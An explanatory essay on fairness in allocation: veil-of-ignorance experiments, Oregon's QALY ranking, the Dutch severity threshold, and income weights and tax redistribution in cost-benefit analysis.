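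Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, ran seven experiments with a total of 6,261 people. In one, participants judged whether it is acceptable to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five others. Some first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people, and said what they would want for their own sake. Pushing would give them a five in six chance of survival, and not pushing a one in six chance. These participants were more likely to approve of pushing than those who had not done the exercise.

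The researchers tested whether thinking about probabilities was enough to cause this shift. In an experiment about a self-driving car that could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger, the control group imagined having a nine in ten chance of being the passenger. This group was less willing to sacrifice the passenger than people who had imagined an equal chance of being each of the ten, so impartiality seems to have contributed to the shift.

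However, everyone in these two cases stands to lose their life, and prioritarian formulas and leximin also rank the outcome with more survivors higher. The experiments are therefore better evidence about constraints on harming people than about whether to prefer Q or R. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023) reports on a choice closer to that one, in which participants decided whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off member of a group or produce the largest total gain. Those who didn't know their own position were more likely to choose helping the worst-off member. So reasoning behind a veil of ignorance seems to lead people to favour the greater number in one kind of case and the worse off in another.

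People can also lean towards protecting the worst off when they are not behind a veil of ignorance. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* (2026), 68 participants decided whether one person should bear a large harm or a group should share a larger total. On average, they chose to have the group share the harm in 59% of trials, which reduced the greatest harm to any individual but increased the total.

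Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, argue that if a veil of ignorance removes bias and works reliably, a judgment that most people make behind it has some evidence in its favour. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Nagel's objection that a gamble I would accept for myself may be unfair to the person who loses. Experiments on what people choose behind the veil can't establish whether we should use those choices to settle conflicts between people.

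Researchers can also ask people with nothing at stake. In *Fairness Across the World*, Ingvild Almås and colleagues had more than 65,000 people in 60 countries divide money between two workers. They varied whether luck or performance had made one worker richer, and whether some money was lost in transferring it to the other. The source of the inequality affected people's choices much more than the cost of reducing it. The dominant view in Western countries, but not elsewhere, was that inequality is acceptable when it comes from performance but not when it comes from luck. Welfarists can't give basic importance to how an inequality arose, however they weight people's welfare, so these results are evidence that many people reject welfarism.

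### Oregon's ranking of treatments

In 1990, a commission in Oregon drafted a ranking of treatments for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It ranked them by cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a measure on which a year in full health counts as one and a year in poor health as less. The draft placed tooth capping above surgery for acute appendicitis, which is fatal without treatment. If the state had paid for treatments in that order until its money ran out, it could have capped teeth and left people to die of appendicitis. After a public outcry, Oregon stopped ranking treatments by cost-effectiveness.

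Some invented figures show how this happens. Suppose a $50 tooth cap gives a patient a twentieth of a QALY, and a $50,000 operation gives a dying patient forty. The cap costs $1,000 per QALY and the operation $1,250, so the cap ranks higher. The price of one operation would pay for a thousand caps, which together give fifty QALYs, even though no single dental patient gains anything close to forty.

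People could object to this ranking for two reasons. First, they may think a QALY should count for more when it goes to someone facing a severe illness. A Norwegian government committee proposed counting QALYs for people with large health burdens three times as much as QALYs for people with small ones. This weighting would put our operation ahead of the cap, but not if the operation cost $150,000. Second, they may think that no number of minor dental problems should outweigh a life, whatever the treatments cost. The outcry in Oregon could have come from either objection.

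### The Dutch threshold

A Dutch advisory council proposed a policy of the second kind in 2006. Under its plan, the state would not pay to treat conditions that take away less than a tenth of the value of each year. For other conditions, it would pay at most €80,000 times the annual burden for each healthy year gained, with the burden running from zero for full health to one for death. Voorhoeve works out what this implies for people who would otherwise live to 80.

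| Condition | Annual burden | Healthy years lost | Limit per healthy year | Limit per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death at 20 | 1 | 60 | €80,000 | €4,800,000 |
| Paraplegia from age 20 | 0.3 | 18 | €24,000 | €432,000 |
| Impotence for ten years | 0.1 | 1 | €8,000 | €8,000 |
| Toenail fungus | Below 0.1 | Not counted | None | None |

Twelve cases of paraplegia would therefore take priority over one death, and 600 cases of impotence would equal it, but no number of fungal infections would matter. A condition's burden counts twice, because it affects both the number of healthy years lost and the price put on each year. If one condition is half as severe as another and lasts as long, the state would pay only a quarter as much to cure it.

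Voorhoeve defends the general approach but not the threshold. Suppose an illness takes away 0.09 of a healthy year every year from age 20 to 80. The patient loses 5.4 healthy years in total, but the plan would pay nothing for a cure, even though it would pay to prevent the loss of a single healthy year to impotence. Voorhoeve doesn't think a young man has to give up five years of his own life to save a stranger, so on his test this patient's claim is relevant even when others are dying.

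He suggests measuring a person's loss over a whole lifetime, and tentatively puts the threshold at no more than a third of a healthy year. That would be far less restrictive for long-lasting conditions. An ailment that lasted sixty years would count if it took away just 0.006 of a healthy year annually.

The philosopher John Broome doubts that anyone in practical health care believes in such thresholds. British hospitals give painkillers to patients with headaches, and he has never heard anyone object, though the money would eventually be enough to cure a few people of severe illnesses. Voorhoeve replies that comfortable patients may recover better and talk more openly to staff, and that voters may be more willing to fund hospitals that treat patients well. Usually minor ailments can also become serious. Toenail fungus, for example, occasionally leads to dangerous infections, and treating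 everyone who has it may be cheaper than finding out who is at risk.

These are good reasons to treat some minor ailments, but they make the policy harder to test against practice, because someone who adds up all benefits would also hand out the painkillers. The two views differ only when treating a minor ailment does nothing to prevent serious harm, and in those cases Voorhoeve would have to tell the hospital to stop treating it.

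The Dutch government at first rejected the council's plan, but a later coalition endorsed its outline in 2012. According to Luptakova and Voorhoeve, the national health care institute has since replaced the sliding scale with three bands. It allows up to €20,000 per QALY for burdens between 0.1 and 0.4, €50,000 for burdens up to 0.7, and €80,000 above that. It has kept the rule that people with burdens below 0.1 have no claim on money that could save lives.

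### Cost-benefit analysis and income weights

Governments also have to compare benefits of different kinds, such as cleaner air and shorter journeys. In cost-benefit analysis, economists estimate the most that each person who gains from a policy would pay for it, and how much money each person who loses would need to be no worse off. They favour the policy if the gainers would pay more in total than the losers would need. This is Kaldor's compensation test in practice, so it too favours people who can afford to pay more.

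Income weights can correct for this. The elasticity of marginal utility measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person's income rises. If the elasticity is η, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1 divided by income to the power of η. A dollar to someone on $20,000 then counts (100,000 ÷ 20,000)^η, or 5^η, times as much as a dollar to someone on $100,000.

| Elasticity | Weight of the poorer person's dollar |
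|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 1 |
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 5 |
| 1.3 | 8.1 |
| 1.4 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 25 |

In the earlier example of the airstrip and the bus service, fairly small weights reverse both verdicts. The bus service passes if a villager's pound counts for more than two of the millionaire's, and the airstrip fails if a villager's pound counts for more than two and a half. If the millionaire has fifty times a villager's income, an elasticity of just 0.25 reverses both verdicts.

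The choice of elasticity matters more in closer cases. A policy that gave the poorer person in the table one dollar and took nine dollars from the richer one would pass at an elasticity of 1.4 but fail at 1.3. Economists estimate the elasticity from evidence such as how people save and insure themselves, and the estimates vary a good deal. These weights reflect only how money affects people's welfare, so a prioritarian would add further weight for people whose welfare is low.

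In November 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. The new version allowed but did not require agencies to use income weights, and recommended an elasticity of 1.4. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version, under which agencies should describe who gains and who loses, but which contains no instruction to weight the results. The 2022 edition of the UK Treasury's Green Book, which guides the appraisal of public spending, uses an elasticity of 1.3.

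Income weights can mislead when analysts apply them to figures that already adjust for income. US agencies generally put the same dollar value on a small reduction in anyone's risk of death, regardless of income. Suppose a safety rule would cost each resident of a poor town $50. Each would pay only $20 for the extra safety, but the agency values it at $100, so the rule passes even though every resident would rather keep the money. Multiplying the $100 by an income weight would correct for poverty a second time. An analyst who wants to use weights should apply them to what the residents themselves would pay.

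### Whether to leave redistribution to taxes

Many economists think governments should use taxes and benefits to redistribute income, and judge other policies by their unweighted totals. Suppose a regulation that gives a poor person one dollar and costs a rich person nine passes at 1.4. If the government instead taxed the rich person eight dollars and gave the poor person two, both would be better off than under the regulation, even though the other six dollars would be lost.

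The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that redistributing through regulations discourages people from earning more, just as redistributing through taxes does. If a rule takes more from people as their incomes rise, it reduces their incentive to work and also distorts whatever it regulates. They concluded that the government can usually do better by combining an efficient rule with a change in income tax.

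This is a strong argument for choosing the tax when both options are available. But an agency that regulates air pollution can't change income tax, and the legislature may never make the transfer. If it doesn't, the poor person gets the dollar only if the regulation goes ahead. A transfer that is merely possible doesn't help them, just as Kaldor's losers aren't helped by compensation that the gainers could pay but don't.
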